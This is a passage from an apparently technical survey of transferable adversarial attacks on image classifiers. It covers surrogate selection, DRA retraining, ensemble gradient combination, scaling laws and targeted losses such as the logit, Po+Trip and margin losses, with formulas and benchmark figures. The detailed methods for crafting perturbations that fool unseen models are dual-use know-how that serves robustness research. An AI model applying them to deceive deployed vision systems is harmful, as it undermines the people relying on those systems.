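| BSR | Shuffles and rotates blocks | 90.8 | 54.3 | 84.5 |
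| L2T | Learns which transformations to combine | 90.7 | 63.2 | 85.5 |
| OPS | Combines transformations with random perturbations | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.5 |

DEM differs from DIM mainly in averaging gradients over several copies of the image, each resized by a different factor, before each step. This change alone raises the average from 50.9% to 76.4%. Much of the progress since DIM therefore comes from computing more gradients.

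DeCoWA and BSR change the local layout of the image, which Wang and colleagues consider more useful than changing it globally. A detail that a network relies on, such as an animal's ear, then has a different position or shape in each copy. BSR shuffles blocks of the image to make different models attend to the same parts, so that a perturbation aimed at those parts works on all of them.

OPS averages gradients over both transformations, as DIM and SIM do, and random perturbations, as VMI-FGSM does. Its lead is largest on the hardest transfers. From ResNet-50 to the vision transformer, it succeeds 90.6% of the time, compared with 68.4% for MEF and 14.5% for plain MI-FGSM. The benchmark fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradients computed per step, so these figures are a better measure of each attack's strength than of its efficiency.

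## Choice of surrogate models and why perturbations transfer

The methods described so far change how the attacker calculates or applies the gradient, but changing the surrogate model can matter just as much. In the February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, MI-FGSM fooled a vision transformer 14.5% of the time with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and 75.3% of the time with a ResNet-50 that had been trained further to serve as a surrogate. What two separately trained networks have in common helps explain why.

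### Boundaries, gradients and features

A classifier's decision boundary is the surface in the space of all possible images where its label changes. Dong and colleagues attribute transfer to different networks having similar boundaries. If two networks separate "panda" from "gibbon" in nearly the same place, a perturbation that takes an image well past one boundary usually takes it past the other. Instead of testing this themselves, they relied on *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), which plotted the regions that several networks assign to each class around an image. Such plots show only a two-dimensional slice of a space with more than 100,000 dimensions.

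Similar boundaries would explain why perturbations transfer better when they use the whole budget. If, in some direction, the surrogate's boundary is 5 colour steps from the image and the victim's is 8, an attack that stops as soon as it fools the surrogate will fail on the victim, but one that continues to 16 will succeed. For this reason, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, chose attacks that look for the most confident mistake within the budget rather than the smallest change that causes one.

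One explanation for transfer is that the surrogate's loss and the victim's loss rise in similar directions, so a perturbation that raises one also raises the other. This is easier to test than whether the two models have similar decision boundaries, because an experimenter with access to both can compute their input gradients and measure the angle between them.

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) attributed transfer to patterns in the training data. Photographs contain patterns, such as faint textures, that help to predict the label but mean nothing to people. Networks trained for accuracy learn these "non-robust features", so a perturbation that adds the patterns of another class can fool every network that has learned them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by altering training images until a network gave each one a chosen wrong label, then training a new network on the altered images with those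 wrong labels. To a person, almost every image in this training set was mislabelled, yet the new network classified ordinary test images far better than chance. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that occur with the chosen classes in ordinary images.

These three explanations are compatible. Networks that learn the same features from similar data should end up with similar boundaries. Near a boundary, the gradient is roughly perpendicular to it, so similar boundaries also mean similar gradients. But the evidence for all three is dated. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) list ten theories of transfer and object that researchers tested most of them with simple attacks, large perturbation budgets, or victim models with weak or no defences.

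### How much the victim's loss rises

Demontis and colleagues derive the effect of a transferred attack from the same linear approximation that FGSM uses. Write ĝ for the surrogate's gradient and g for the victim's, both at the original image. The attacker moves every colour value by ε in the direction of the surrogate's sign, so the victim's loss rises by about

$$\Delta J_{\text{victim}} \approx \varepsilon \sum_i \operatorname{sign}(\hat{g}_i)\, g_i$$

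Each value where the signs agree adds to the victim's loss, and each value where they differ lowers it. With the victim's own gradient, every term would be positive and the rise would be ε times the sum of |gᵢ|. The transferred attack achieves a fraction of that:

$$\frac{\sum_i \operatorname{sign}(\hat{g}_i)\, g_i}{\sum_i |g_i|} = 2a - 1$$

Here, a is the share of the victim's total absolute slope that belongs to colour values where the surrogate's and victim's slopes have the same sign. Suppose the surrogate's slopes are 0.05, −0.02 and 0.01 and the victim's are 0.03, 0.01 and 0.02. The signs agree on the first and third values, so a is five-sixths. With a budget of 16, the victim's loss rises by 16 × (0.03 − 0.01 + 0.02), or 0.64, which is two-thirds of the 0.96 that a white-box attack would achieve. This rise depends on the sizes of the victim's slopes, but only on the signs of the surrogate's.

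An attack can transfer even when the surrogate's and victim's gradients are nearly at right angles, because the input has so many dimensions. In the earlier example with 268,203 colour values, a white-box step of 16 raised the loss by 4.3. If the surrogate's gradient signs match the victim's on values that account for 55% of the victim's total absolute gradient, the loss rises by a tenth as much (55% minus 45%), or 0.43. From a starting loss of 0.17, this lowers the probability of the true label from 84% to 55%. Agreement of 70% lowers it to 15%.

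For attacks with an L2 budget, the corresponding fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

$$R = \frac{\hat{g} \cdot g}{\|\hat{g}\|_2\, \|g\|_2}$$

Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. For the digits, they trained victim models to tell 8s from 9s on 5,900 images and surrogates on 5,900 different ones. The classifiers ranged from linear models to small neural networks, each in a simpler and a more complex version. Perturbations transferred better when the surrogate's gradients pointed closer to the direction of the victim's, as the formula predicts. The simpler version of each model also had smaller input gradients and was harder to attack, which fits the part of the formula that depends on the victim.

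These experiments are much smaller than any on ImageNet. The formula is also only a first-order approximation, and over 16 colour steps it is as unreliable as the approximation behind FGSM. In an iterative attack, the formula applies to each small step separately, so the two models' gradients have to stay aligned along the attacker's whole path.

### Smoother surrogates

Demontis and colleagues identified a third factor, besides the size of the victim's gradient and its alignment with the surrogate's. It is how much the surrogate's loss at a given point would change if its owner trained it again on a different sample of data:

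$$V(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_D\left[J_D(x, y)^2\right] - \mathbb{E}_D\left[J_D(x, y)\right]^2$$

The average is over training sets D drawn from the same source. If this variance is large, many of the peaks in the surrogate's loss are due to its particular training set, and an attack that climbs one of them may fail even against the same model trained on another such set. Simpler, more strongly regularised models vary less and usually made better surrogates. This comparison is valid only between models of the same type, because the complexity of a linear classifier and that of a neural network are not on the same scale.

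Variance tuning has to average out the ripples in the surrogate's loss at every step of every attack, whereas a smoother surrogate has smaller ripples. In the earlier example of a rippled loss, a single gradient would have the right sign everywhere if the ripple were a tenth as high.

Training a surrogate to agree with another network can make it smoother. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) trains the surrogate further to bring its predictions closer to those of a separately trained "witness" model. This made the surrogate's input gradients smaller on ordinary images, on images with random noise and, most of all, on images altered by PGD. The loss was also flatter around the adversarial examples, although PGD is not designed to find flat regions. In the benchmark, aligning a ResNet-50 surrogate raised MI-FGSM's average success rate on seven undefended victims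 from 34.3% to 72.6%. Alignment changes both the surrogate's smoothness and its agreement with other models, so this gain does not show how much each contributes.

### Retraining a surrogate to follow the data

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) described the retrained ResNet-50 from the start of this section in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*. They reasoned that any classifier performs poorly on images unlike its training data, so an untargeted attack should make a photograph of a dog look less like normal photographs of dogs. Their method, the distribution-relevant attack (DRA), retrains the surrogate until its gradient points roughly in that direction.

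In mathematical terms, the gradient of log p(y|x), the log of the probability that the surrogate gives to class y, should match the gradient of log p_D(x|y), where p_D(x|y) is the density of real images of that class. Nobody knows this density. Zhu, Chen and colleagues borrowed a technique from image generation, called score matching, which uses integration by parts to remove the unknown density from the calculation. The remaining penalty contains only the surrogate's own derivatives:

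$$L_{\text{DCG}} = \mathbb{E}\left[ \|\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)\|_2^2 + 2 \operatorname{tr}\left( \nabla_x^2 \log p(y \mid x) \right) \right]$$

The average runs over the training images. An example with one colour value, x, shows that the penalty works. Suppose x is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, so the true gradient of the log density is −(x − m)/s². If the surrogate's gradient is −k(x − m), the average penalty is k²s² − 2k. This is smallest when k = 1/s², which makes the surrogate's gradient equal to the true one, even though computing the penalty doesn't require the density.

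The first term of the penalty discourages steep slopes, which makes the surrogate smoother. The second term is the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the second derivatives for each colour value. Lowering it makes the probability of the true class decrease in every direction away from a real image. Computing the trace exactly would take a separate backward pass for each colour value, so the method estimates it from one random direction per image.

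Zhu, Chen and colleagues added six times this penalty to the ordinary classification loss and retrained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 20 passes through the data. Each pass takes 8 hours on one graphics processor, so retraining takes about a week. Each attack then takes no more computation than before. With a perturbation budget of 16 and ten steps of PGD, retraining raised the attack success rate from 17.6% to 92.6% against Inception-ResNet v2 and from 3.8% to 58.5% against a vision transformer.

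The table gives the benchmark's average success rates in percent and shows where the retrained surrogate helps most. MEF, the best gradient method, and OPS, the best image transformation, both used an ordinary ResNet-50.

| Attack | Seven undefended victims | Five defences | All 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, ordinary surrogate | 34.3 | 31.5 | 38.3 |
| MEF, ordinary surrogate | 86.7 | 60.3 | 77.5 |
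| OPS, ordinary surrogate | 96.5 | 82.0 | 91.2 |
| MI-FGSM, DRA surrogate | 88.2 | 82.3 | 86.4 |

The last column includes white-box success on the surrogate. DRA leads MEF by almost nine points in that column, almost entirely because of the defended models. On undefended victims, DRA and MEF perform nearly equally, although MI-FGSM computes only one gradient per step and MEF computes many. OPS outperforms both on undefended victims without any retraining.

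These results do not settle whether DRA works for the reason Zhu, Chen and colleagues give. Their evidence is that a detector for unusual images rated DRA's adversarial examples as less like ordinary photographs than PGD's. However, the penalty also makes the surrogate smoother, and their main comparison does not separate the two effects. The theory also has a gap, because the retraining aims at a gradient that even a perfect classifier would not have. By Bayes' rule, the gradient of a perfect classifier's log probability is the gradient of log p_D(x|y) minus the gradient of log p_D(x), the log density of images of any class, and the retraining targets only the first term.

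### A little robustness and a lot

Adversarial training also makes a surrogate smoother. For a small budget ε, training on the worst perturbation adds about ε times the sum of |gᵢ| to the loss, so the network learns to have smaller gradients. With a very small budget, it probably still relies on much the same features as an ordinary network, and its gradient signs still agree with those of ordinary victims. With a larger budget, it has to stop relying on the fragile features that ordinary networks use, and the agreement declines. Djilani and colleagues cite earlier experiments with mildly perturbed training images that also suggest smoothness and gradient similarity are the relevant factors in transfer.

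Their own experiments compared an ordinary wide ResNet surrogate with a strongly robust one, trained to resist strong white-box attacks, at a budget of 4. Against an undefended ResNet-50, the robust surrogate lowered success by an average of 35.2 percentage points across a range of attacks, two of which also query the victim. The success rate of one transferred attack, Ghost Networks, which makes random changes inside the surrogate, fell from 49.4% to 18.0%. Against robust victims, the robust surrogate raised success by an average of 6.4 points. Ghost Networks' success rate rose from 0.5% to 8.2% against a robust Swin transformer.

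An attacker who knows whether the victim was adversarially trained can therefore choose a better surrogate. The drop against undefended victims may be partly due to the small perturbation budget, since changing a robust surrogate's label usually takes a larger perturbation.

### Attacking several surrogates at once

If the attacker does not know which surrogate is most like the victim, they can use several. Suppose each surrogate's slope for a colour value is the sum of a part shared by all models and a random part of its own, which is typically five times as large. A single surrogate's slope then has the same sign as the shared part 58% of the time. This rises to 66% for the average of 4 surrogates and 95% for the average of 64. These figures assume that the random parts are independent, which is optimistic for networks trained on the same photographs.

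Dong and colleagues compared three ways of combining K surrogates with weights w_k that add up to 1. The first averages the logits l_k and applies one softmax to the result:

$$J_{\text{logits}} = -\log \operatorname{softmax}\left( \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, l_k(x) \right)_y$$

The second averages the probabilities that the surrogates give to the true label, and the third averages their losses:

$$J_{\text{prob}} = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p_k(y \mid x), \qquad J_{\text{loss}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \log p_k(y \mid x)$$

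In each test, they used MI-FGSM to attack three undefended models together and measured success on a fourth. The table gives the success rates in percent, along with the best rate MI-FGSM achieved on the fourth model with only one of the three as the surrogate.

| Held-out victim | Best single surrogate | Logits | Probabilities | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 69.8 | 87.9 | 83.3 | 81.9 |
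| Inception v4 | 62.1 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 72.5 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 54.9 | 76.5 | 73.9 | 70.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 50.6 | 69.6 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

Averaging the logits worked best every time, and beat the best single surrogate by 18 to 22 points. Dong and colleagues suggest that logits preserve more detail about each model's output. Averaging logits may also help because it gives more weight to surrogates that the attack has barely affected. Suppose one surrogate still gives the true label a probability of 99% and another gives it 50%. The attack has made little progress on the first, so it needs to focus there. But the first supplies only 2% of the combined gradient, measured at the logits, if the attacker averages losses, and only 4% if they average probabilities. If they average logits, both models share one softmax, so each supplies half.

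I-FGSM usually transfers worse than FGSM from a single surrogate, but better from several. With three surrogates and averaged logits, I-FGSM fooled Inception v3 72.1% of the time, compared with 45.7% for FGSM. This supports the idea that I-FGSM overfits to a single surrogate, because a perturbation that has to fool three networks cannot rely on features specific to one of them.

### When the gradients disagree

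Averaging works less well if the surrogates' gradients largely cancel. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) increased the number of surrogates from 1 to 30 and found that the average gradient in MI-FGSM shrank towards zero. They suspect that the gradients of ordinary models point in more or less random directions. The average of thirty equally long gradients at right angles to one another would be only 18% as long as each one. A short average does not by itself slow MI-FGSM, which uses only the sign of the running sum. The harm must come from the average's direction, which may not work very well against any of the surrogates.

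Several methods try to reconcile the gradients:

- SVRE (stochastic variance reduced ensemble) uses the differences between the surrogates' gradients to correct their average, which makes the direction steadier.
- AdaEA changes the weight of each surrogate during the attack and reduces the disagreement between gradients.
- CWA (common weakness attack) looks for a place where the surrogates' best perturbations lie close together and their losses are flat.

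For a targeted attack, where the loss should be low, CWA approximates each surrogate's loss around its own nearest minimum pᵢ:

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \left[ J_i(p_i) + \frac{1}{2} (x - p_i)^\top H_i\, (x - p_i) \right]$$

Here T is the number of surrogates and Hᵢ is the Hessian, which measures how sharply the loss curves. For example, if two surrogates have one-dimensional losses with minima at 2 and 6 and a curvature of 0.5, each loss at the midpoint is 1.0 above its minimum. Moving the minima to 3 and 5 reduces this gap to 0.25, and cutting the curvature to 0.1 instead reduces it to 0.2. CWA tries both to bring the minima closer together and to reduce the curvature.

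With only a few surrogates, these methods bring little or no benefit. Wang and colleagues attacked four convolutional networks jointly, with a budget of 16. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, over all 13 models, including the four surrogates, and over the four transformers, none of which was a surrogate.

| Method | All 13 models | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 66.8 | 54.4 |
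| SVRE | 66.2 | 54.2 |
| AdaEA | 67.1 | 54.1 |
| CWA | 59.7 | 39.7 |
| MBA | 74.1 | 71.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that methods which adapt the weights or regularise the gradients outperform plain averaging, but their own figures do not support this for SVRE, AdaEA or CWA. MBA, which performs best by a clear margin, instead fine-tunes a surrogate once to estimate a distribution of plausible weights, then attacks many networks drawn from that distribution.

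A single surrogate can outperform a plain ensemble if the attack or the surrogate is changed. Against the four transformers, MI-FGSM succeeded 22.8% of the time with ResNet-50 alone and 54.4% of the time with the four networks together. MEF reached 81.6% with an ordinary ResNet-50, and MI-FGSM reached 82.0% with the DRA version.

### From one surrogate to 64

Reconciling the gradients seems to matter more in large ensembles. Liu and colleagues collected 64 public image classifiers of many designs and ran targeted attacks with random subsets of them. They combined CWA with random changes to the image's frequencies, took 40 steps and used a budget of 8. The test covered 100 images, five target classes and seven victims that were not among the surrogates. The success rate grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of surrogates T:

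$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

Each doubling of the number of surrogates therefore adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. According to Liu and colleagues, the slope α depends on the victim's architecture, and C also depends on the attack's settings and the target class. With success measured from 0 to 1, the mean squared error of the fit was between 0.0023 and 0.0040 for the five target classes, so the typical error was 5 to 6 percentage points.

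The rule is an empirical fit over six doublings, and it must eventually break down because success cannot exceed 100%. Untargeted attacks are easier, so Liu and colleagues had to cut the budget to 2 to see the trend before success levelled off. Results with few surrogates also varied a lot with the random draw. MI-FGSM improved with more surrogates too, but less than the methods that reconcile gradients, and it did not follow the straight line.

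The returns from adding surrogates diminish quickly. If each doubling added 8 points, going from 1 surrogate to 64 would add 48 points, but adding another 48 would take a total of 4,096 surrogates. Computation grows in proportion to the number of surrogates.

Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem about large ensembles. If the surrogates are independent random draws from the same population as the victims, the best perturbation for the ensemble approaches the best one for the whole population as the number of surrogates, T, grows. The distance between the two perturbations shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and the excess loss in proportion to 1/T. They acknowledge that public ImageNet models are not independent draws and that the theorem does not directly imply the logarithmic rule. They found a similar trend when the victims were multimodal models, which take both images and text, although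 results differed greatly between models.

As the number of surrogates grew, the perturbations looked more like the target class. DRA has a similar effect. Zhu, Chen and colleagues computed a targeted perturbation to make a tree frog be classified as corn, and the perturbation itself looked like corn, although they doubled the usual budget to make this easier to see. Both observations come from selected pictures, but they suggest that some of the most widely shared features are meaningful to people.

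### Weaknesses that many models share

A transfer rate shows how often one perturbation works on another model, but not how many different perturbations it would take to fool a whole group of models. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, published a measure of this in October 2026. For a pool of M models and an image x, it is the smallest number of altered images that together fool at least a share 1 − δ of the pool, divided by M:

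$$\text{SAR}_{1-\delta} = \frac{1}{M} \min \left\{ |V| : \text{the images in } V \text{ together fool at least } (1-\delta)M \text{ models} \right\}$$

In a pool of 20 models with a threshold of 85%, the attacker has to fool 17. The measure is 0.05 if one altered image fools all 17, and 0.2 if it takes four images. Finding the minimum number of images is usually impractical, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attack all the models together, set aside those that the first image fools, and repeat the attack on the rest. The result is an upper limit, since a better attack might need fewer images.

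Tests of the measure used MNIST digits and three pools of classifiers. In the first pool, the networks differed only in their random starting weights. In the second, the training methods and data also differed, and in the third, so did the architectures. With a budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker needed considerably more images to fool the most varied pool than to fool either of the others.

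In a second experiment, one network labelled 240,000 images of digits, and 20 varied classifiers were trained further on those labels. Afterwards, substantially fewer altered images were needed to fool 85% of the pool, while the success rate against individual models barely changed, so the same image more often fooled several classifiers. This fits the idea that transfer comes from shared features, although training on the same images may have contributed as well as learning from the same network's labels.

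Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found the same effect in language models. In a pool of eight models, the average number of attacks needed to break all of them fell from 5.4 to 4.1 after they had trained on a single teacher's outputs. The study did not test ImageNet classifiers, but most of those also share training photographs and labels.

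## Targeted attacks

Perturbations that transfer to another model seldom make it predict the class the attacker chose. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested targeted and untargeted attacks on three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They took 100 ImageNet photographs, picked an unrelated target class for each by hand, and optimised the images for 100 iterations on one network at a time. That network gave every image its target label, but the other networks did so for only 0% to 4% of the images. Untargeted attacks of about the same size fooled the other networks 61% to 95% of the time. The perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 colour steps, which is more than a per-value limit of 16 would allow. Even larger perturbations did not help the target labels transfer.

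An untargeted attack only has to move the image out of the region that the victim assigns to the true class, while a targeted attack has to move it into one particular region out of the other 999. Liu and colleagues plotted the labels that the five networks gave to images in a plane around a photograph of an anemone fish, with VGG-16's gradient as one axis and a random direction as the other. The boundary of the true class lay in nearly the same place for all five networks, but further out the labels differed, even among the ResNets. No network assigned more than 21 labels in the whole plane, so about 98% of the classes were absent. The plot covers only one photograph, but it fits the finding that one-step attacks, which search along a single line, almost never reach a chosen class.

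Some target classes are much easier to reach than others. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, ranked the classes by the probability the model assigned them for the original image. An attack aimed at the second-ranked class is hardly different from an untargeted one, and with the cross-entropy loss it transferred 89.9% of the time. The rate fell to 49.7% for the 200th-ranked class and 25.1% for the last.

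Attacking four surrogate networks together raised the targeted success rate on a fifth, held-out network to between 11% (GoogLeNet) and 46% (ResNet-50), with perturbations of about 30 colour steps. Liu and colleagues also plotted one of these attacks and found that the held-out network had a region with the target label, centred in almost the same place as the surrogates' regions but much smaller. A targeted attack therefore has to continue well past the point where it fools the surrogates.

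### Momentum towards a chosen class

Dong and colleagues turned MI-FGSM into a targeted attack by computing the loss on the target class y* and reversing the direction of the step:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t^*, y^*)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t^*, y^*)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1}^* = x_t^* - \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

Momentum improves targeted transfer much less than untargeted transfer. Zhao and colleagues found that adding only momentum, or only the blurred gradients of TIM, barely improved poor results, while adding the random resizing of DIM improved them a lot. They argue that momentum stabilises the direction of the attack but cannot aim it more accurately at a class. Resizing the image differently at every step keeps the attack from relying on details that work only on the surrogate. Most targeted attacks now combine all three methods.

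### The shrinking gradient

Researchers have often blamed the cross-entropy loss for weak targeted transfer. Write c for the target class. The loss and its slopes with respect to the logits are

$$J = -z_c + \log \sum_k \exp(z_k), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_c} = -(1 - p_c), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i \;\; \text{for } i \neq c$$

At the start of a targeted attack, the surrogate gives the target class almost no probability, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the target logit has a magnitude close to 1. Once the probability reaches 0.99, the magnitude is only 0.01. Zhao and colleagues argue that this vanishing gradient makes the attack hard to improve, however many iterations it runs.

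Yet the sign function discards the size of the gradient, and MI-FGSM also divides each gradient by its L1 norm. The gradient with respect to the image shows what remains:

$$\nabla_x J = -(1 - p_c) \left[ \nabla_x z_c - \sum_{i \neq c} q_i\, \nabla_x z_i \right], \qquad q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_{j \neq c} \exp(z_j)}$$

The shrinking factor 1 − p_c multiplies all 268,203 slopes equally, so normalisation cancels it. The weights q depend only on the logits of the rival classes. A gradient with a factor of 0.01 therefore produces the same update as one with a factor of 1. Rounding errors aside, shrinkage alone cannot explain weak transfer from MI-FGSM as Dong and colleagues defined it.

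Shrinking gradients can weaken an attack that adds up gradients without normalising them, as the published algorithm for the Everywhere attack (described below) does. If a colour value has a slope of 1 for ten steps and then a slope of −0.01, the unnormalised sum takes another 1,000 steps to return to zero, while a normalised sum could take about ten. Without normalisation, the attack would keep following its earliest gradients. Some of the reported benefit of other losses may come from avoiding this problem.

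The other possible cause is the direction of the gradient. The bracketed term in the formula raises the target's logit and lowers those of the other classes. It gives most weight to the classes with the highest logits on the surrogate, and these may not be the classes with the highest logits on the victim.

### Po+Trip and the logit loss

Po+Trip, an attack from 2020, tries to make the gradient grow as the image approaches the target. The attacker divides the logits by the sum of their absolute values to get a vector u. The loss is the distance from u to v, a vector with 0.99999 for the target class and 0 for every other class, measured in a curved space (the Poincaré ball):

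$$d(u, v) = \operatorname{arccosh}\left( 1 + \frac{2\|u - v\|_2^2}{(1 - \|u\|_2^2)(1 - \|v\|_2^2)} \right)$$

Distances in this space stretch towards the ball's edge. Moving outward from the centre, the slope of the distance is 2 at the centre, 10.5 at a radius of 0.9 and about 100 at 0.99. A vector of 1,000 logits gets that close to the edge only if the target's logit is far larger than all the others combined.

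The "Trip" part is a triplet loss, which pulls the image towards the target class y* and away from the original class y:

$$L_{\text{Trip}} = \max\{0,\; D(l, y^*) - D(l, y) + \gamma\}, \qquad D(l, k) = 1 - \frac{|l_k|}{\|l\|_2}$$

Here l is the list of logits and γ is the margin by which the image should be closer to the target class. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) explains that this angular distance removes the effect of the logits' overall size. If the logits have an L2 length of 50, a target logit of 20 gives a distance of 0.6, and doubling every logit doesn't change it.

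Zhao and colleagues proposed something much simpler, which is to drop the softmax and maximise the target's logit:

$$L_{\text{Logit}} = -z_c, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{Logit}}}{\partial z_c} = -1$$

The loss does not depend on the logits of the other classes, and its gradient with respect to the target logit is constant. The table gives targeted success rates in percent after 20, 100 and 300 steps, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16. All three attacks also used momentum, TIM and DIM.

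| Victim | Steps | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 20 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 29.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 100 | 39.4 | 53.0 | 63.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 300 | 42.6 | 54.7 | 72.5 |
| VGG-16 | 20 | 17.3 | 18.8 | 24.0 |
| VGG-16 | 100 | 27.3 | 34.2 | 55.7 |
| VGG-16 | 300 | 30.4 | 34.4 | 62.7 |
| Inception v3 | 20 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Inception v3 | 100 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
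| Inception v3 | 300 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 9.4 |

The logit loss needs about 300 steps to reach its full advantage over cross-entropy. On DenseNet-121, it leads by 2.4 points after 20 steps and by 29.9 after 300. Each step moved a colour value by 2, so eight steps are enough to reach the perturbation limit. Further steps presumably help because the target's logit keeps rising after the surrogate is fooled, and because each step tests the perturbation on a differently resized image. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024) likewise reports that targeted attacks converge in about 300 iterations and untargeted ones in about 10. The 300 steps took around three seconds per image.

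Earlier studies usually stopped after 20 steps or fewer, which could reverse the ranking of two attacks. In a test with several surrogates, Po+Trip did better than cross-entropy after 20 steps (56.8% against 51.6%) but worse after 100 (84.4% against 87.7%). Zhao and colleagues suggest that Po+Trip's growing gradients make its steps too large, causing it to overshoot. This explanation has the same weakness as the one about vanishing gradients, because a signed step always has length α. Gradient size could matter only through an unnormalised running sum.

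The choice of surrogate still matters more than the choice of loss. Targeted attacks using the logit loss succeeded 13.2% of the time when transferred from VGG-16 to DenseNet-121, but only 5.3% of the time from Inception v3. Zhao and colleagues also attacked four surrogates together and submitted 100 images to Google Cloud Vision, which returns up to ten labels. The target class appeared among the labels for 18% of the images with the logit loss and 7% with cross-entropy. With either loss, the true class disappeared from the list for 51% of the images, so the logit loss helped only with the harder goal of making the target class appear.

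### Margin losses

In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) tracked the logits of 50 images during attacks on ResNet-50. With cross-entropy, the margin between the target's logit and those of competing classes rose quickly, then levelled off at about 10. After that, all the logits fell together. With Po+Trip, the margin did the same but took slightly longer to level off. With the logit loss, the margin kept growing, although the logits of some other classes also rose considerably.

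They proposed three ways to keep the margin growing:

- Temperature: divide every logit by a constant τ before the softmax. If cross-entropy stalls at a margin of 10, a temperature of 5 moves that point to 50.
- Margin: divide every logit by the current gap between the two highest. The rescaled gap is then always 1, so the target's probability stays below 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%.
- Angle: minimise the angle between the features that enter the surrogate's last layer and that layer's weights for the target class.

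A higher temperature also changes the direction of the gradient. Suppose the surrogate gives two rival classes logits of 8 and 6, and the other 997 logits of 0. Ordinary cross-entropy directs 68% of its push against the strongest rival. At a temperature of 20, that share falls to 0.15%, and the attack pushes almost equally against all 999 rivals. It therefore acts much like the logit loss, and Weng and colleagues found that the two produced very similar curves.

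The temperature experiment changes both the size and the direction of the gradient, so it cannot separate their effects. The Carlini–Wagner loss allows a better comparison. It widens the gap between the target's logit and that of the strongest competing class, and its slope does not shrink as the target's probability rises. Zhao and colleagues found that it did consistently worse than the logit loss. This suggests that focusing on the surrogate's strongest competing class hurts transfer, although some versions of the loss stop once the gap reaches a preset size, which could also worsen its results.

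Suppressing other high-scoring classes does not always weaken a targeted attack. The SH attack raises the target's logit and suppresses those classes only in directions that do not interfere with the target. In *Everywhere Attack*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues compared it with other losses, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. SH averaged 40.9% on four victims, slightly higher than a margin loss (39.9%) and the logit loss (38.6%). *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024), a follow-up to the work of Weng and colleagues, points out that an attacker has to choose the best of the three margin methods again for each new surrogate. It replaces them with a single Gaussian-based rescaling that outperforms the logit loss.

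### Mixing features and planting many targets

During the attack, clean feature mixup (CFM) randomly mixes the surrogate's features for the altered image with those of ordinary photographs, after certain convolutional layers and every fully connected layer. If a unit has a value of 4 for the altered image and 0 for another photograph, a 25% mix reduces it to 3. The perturbation therefore has to produce evidence for the target class that remains effective when mixed with features of other objects. In Zeng and colleagues' comparison, CFM averaged a 60.9% success rate with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, more than 22 points above the logit loss. With Inception v3, a poor surrogate, CFM reached 12.7%, compared with 2.1% for the logit loss.

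The Everywhere attack is based on the observation that different models focus on different image regions for the target class. When Zeng and colleagues attacked VGG-16 to make it classify an image as a marmoset, the evidence for that class was in the lower part of a flower crown, while ResNet-50's attention for the same class was on the lower right of the picture. Models tend to focus on the same regions for the true class, which helps explain why untargeted attacks transfer more easily.

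Since the attacker cannot know where the victim will look, Everywhere tries to put the target in many places at once:

1. Divide the image into a grid of 4 by 4 blocks and choose nine of them at random.
2. Make nine new images, each containing one of the blocks in its original position and the dataset's average colour everywhere else.
3. Compute the targeted loss on these nine images and the whole image together.
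4. Update the perturbation with the combined gradient and repeat with new blocks.

With cross-entropy loss and VGG-16 as the surrogate, the attack raised the share of ResNet-50's attention region that overlapped with VGG-16's from 0.38 to 0.65. Adding the attack to the logit loss raised average success from 38.6% to 49.7% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and from 2.1% to 8.4% with Inception v3. It also raised CFM's average success from 60.9% to 69.8%. However, each step processes ten images instead of one, so some of the gain may come from averaging more gradients.

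Perturbations designed to work on any photograph show what targeted attacks add to an image. Zhao and colleagues started from a plain grey image, computed one perturbation per class on VGG-16, and added it to 1,000 photographs. VGG-16 gave the target label to 65.9% of them when the perturbation was computed with the logit loss, and to 20.1% with cross-entropy. Zeng and colleagues made such a perturbation for "chickadee", and it looked like one large bird after they increased its contrast. The version made with the Everywhere attack contained at least four small birds.

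Zhao and colleagues conclude that targeted transfer depends on features that many models share and people can recognise, whereas an untargeted attack can succeed with non-robust features alone. Results from surrogates with slight adversarial training fit this view, since these models rely less on fragile patterns. When Zeng and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with a slightly adversarially trained version, the logit loss attack's success rate rose from 38.6% to 46.0% on the same four victim models, and from 9.1% to 26.1% on Inception v3.

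### Trained generators

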